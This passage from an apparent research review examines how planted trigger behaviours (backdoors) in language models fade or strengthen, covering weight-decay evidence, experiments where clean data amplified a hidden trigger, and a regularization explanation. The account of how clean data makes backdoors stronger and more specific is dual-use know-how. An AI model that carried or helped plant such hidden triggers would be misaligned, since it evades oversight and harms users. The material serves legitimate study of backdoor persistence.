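At the two lower learning rates, weight decay made no difference. At the highest rate, the behaviour disappeared completely only with the strongest decay, and Parekh describes strong decay as necessary for that. The evidence is too weak to support this conclusion, because each result appears to come from a single run. A decay of 0.01 left the trigger working twice as often as no decay, and if that 36-percentage-point gap is due to chance, the fall to 0% could be partly due to chance too.

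It is unclear from the arithmetic whether weight decay helps remove the behaviour. With batches of 32, the training would take about 7,000 steps, and a decay of 0.1 at the highest learning rate would shrink an idle weight by up to 7%. That is a small change, but the product of four such weights in a circuit would shrink by up to 25%, which could be enough to remove a behaviour that noise had already weakened. The effect of the learning rate is much clearer and fits Luo and colleagues' account. Raising the rate from 0.00003 to 0.0001 makes noisy forgetting about eleven times as fast.

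Weight decay's role in the fading of trigger behaviours is therefore still essentially unmeasured. Measuring it would require several runs per setting, with the same clean data in the same order and a wider range of decay. Pretraining is the more promising stage to study, because it can last long enough for an unused weight to halve several times. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* cites earlier work in which decay during pretraining caused models to forget individual benchmark questions. Nobody seems to have tracked a trigger behaviour for that long after the last training example that reinforced it, or to have compared how quickly a model relearns a faded trigger behaviour with how quickly a model that never had it learns it.

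### Clean data that strengthens a trigger

Clean data can also strengthen a hidden behaviour when it is part of the same training mixture. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German, had it write lists of numbers, and paired the lists with requests that mentioned a particular name. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned only on these lists, never answered in German. When they added a much larger set of ordinary number lists without the name, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned the name and to none of the others. Training for just as long without the ordinary lists produced no German.

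The effect also occurs with data other than number lists. A model that had learned outdated bird names gave nineteenth-century-style answers to 8.1% of prompts containing the trigger, and to 71.9% after training on a mixture that also included modern bird names. In an experiment with examples of cheating on tests, clean examples raised the rate of harmful or hostile answers from 6.7% to 15.7% when the trigger was present.

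Clarke and colleagues suggest that regularization is part of the reason. In the original examples, the task (writing a list) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so the model could link the behaviour to either. Suppose the task produces an internal signal of 3, the trigger produces a signal of 1, and the behaviour appears when their weighted sum reaches 1. The smallest possible sum of squared weights is then 0.1, with weights of 0.3 for the task and 0.1 for the trigger. The task contributes 0.9 and the trigger only 0.1, so the behaviour doesn't appear when a prompt contains the name but asks for a story. Clean examples of the same task require the task alone to contribute nothing. The trigger's weight then has to rise to 1, which makes the sum of squares ten times as large.

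This resembles the competition between circuits that Varma and colleagues described. In both cases, the penalty affects where a behaviour is stored as well as how strong it is, and a change in the data can move the behaviour.

The clean data in these experiments came with the trigger examples, whereas in the fading experiments it came afterwards, when no trigger examples were left to maintain the circuit. But later clean data can make a trigger more specific. Right after Souly and colleagues planted the German trigger in Pythia, the model sometimes also switched language at phrases that looked like the trigger. Further pretraining on clean data soon corrected most of these mistakes, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly.
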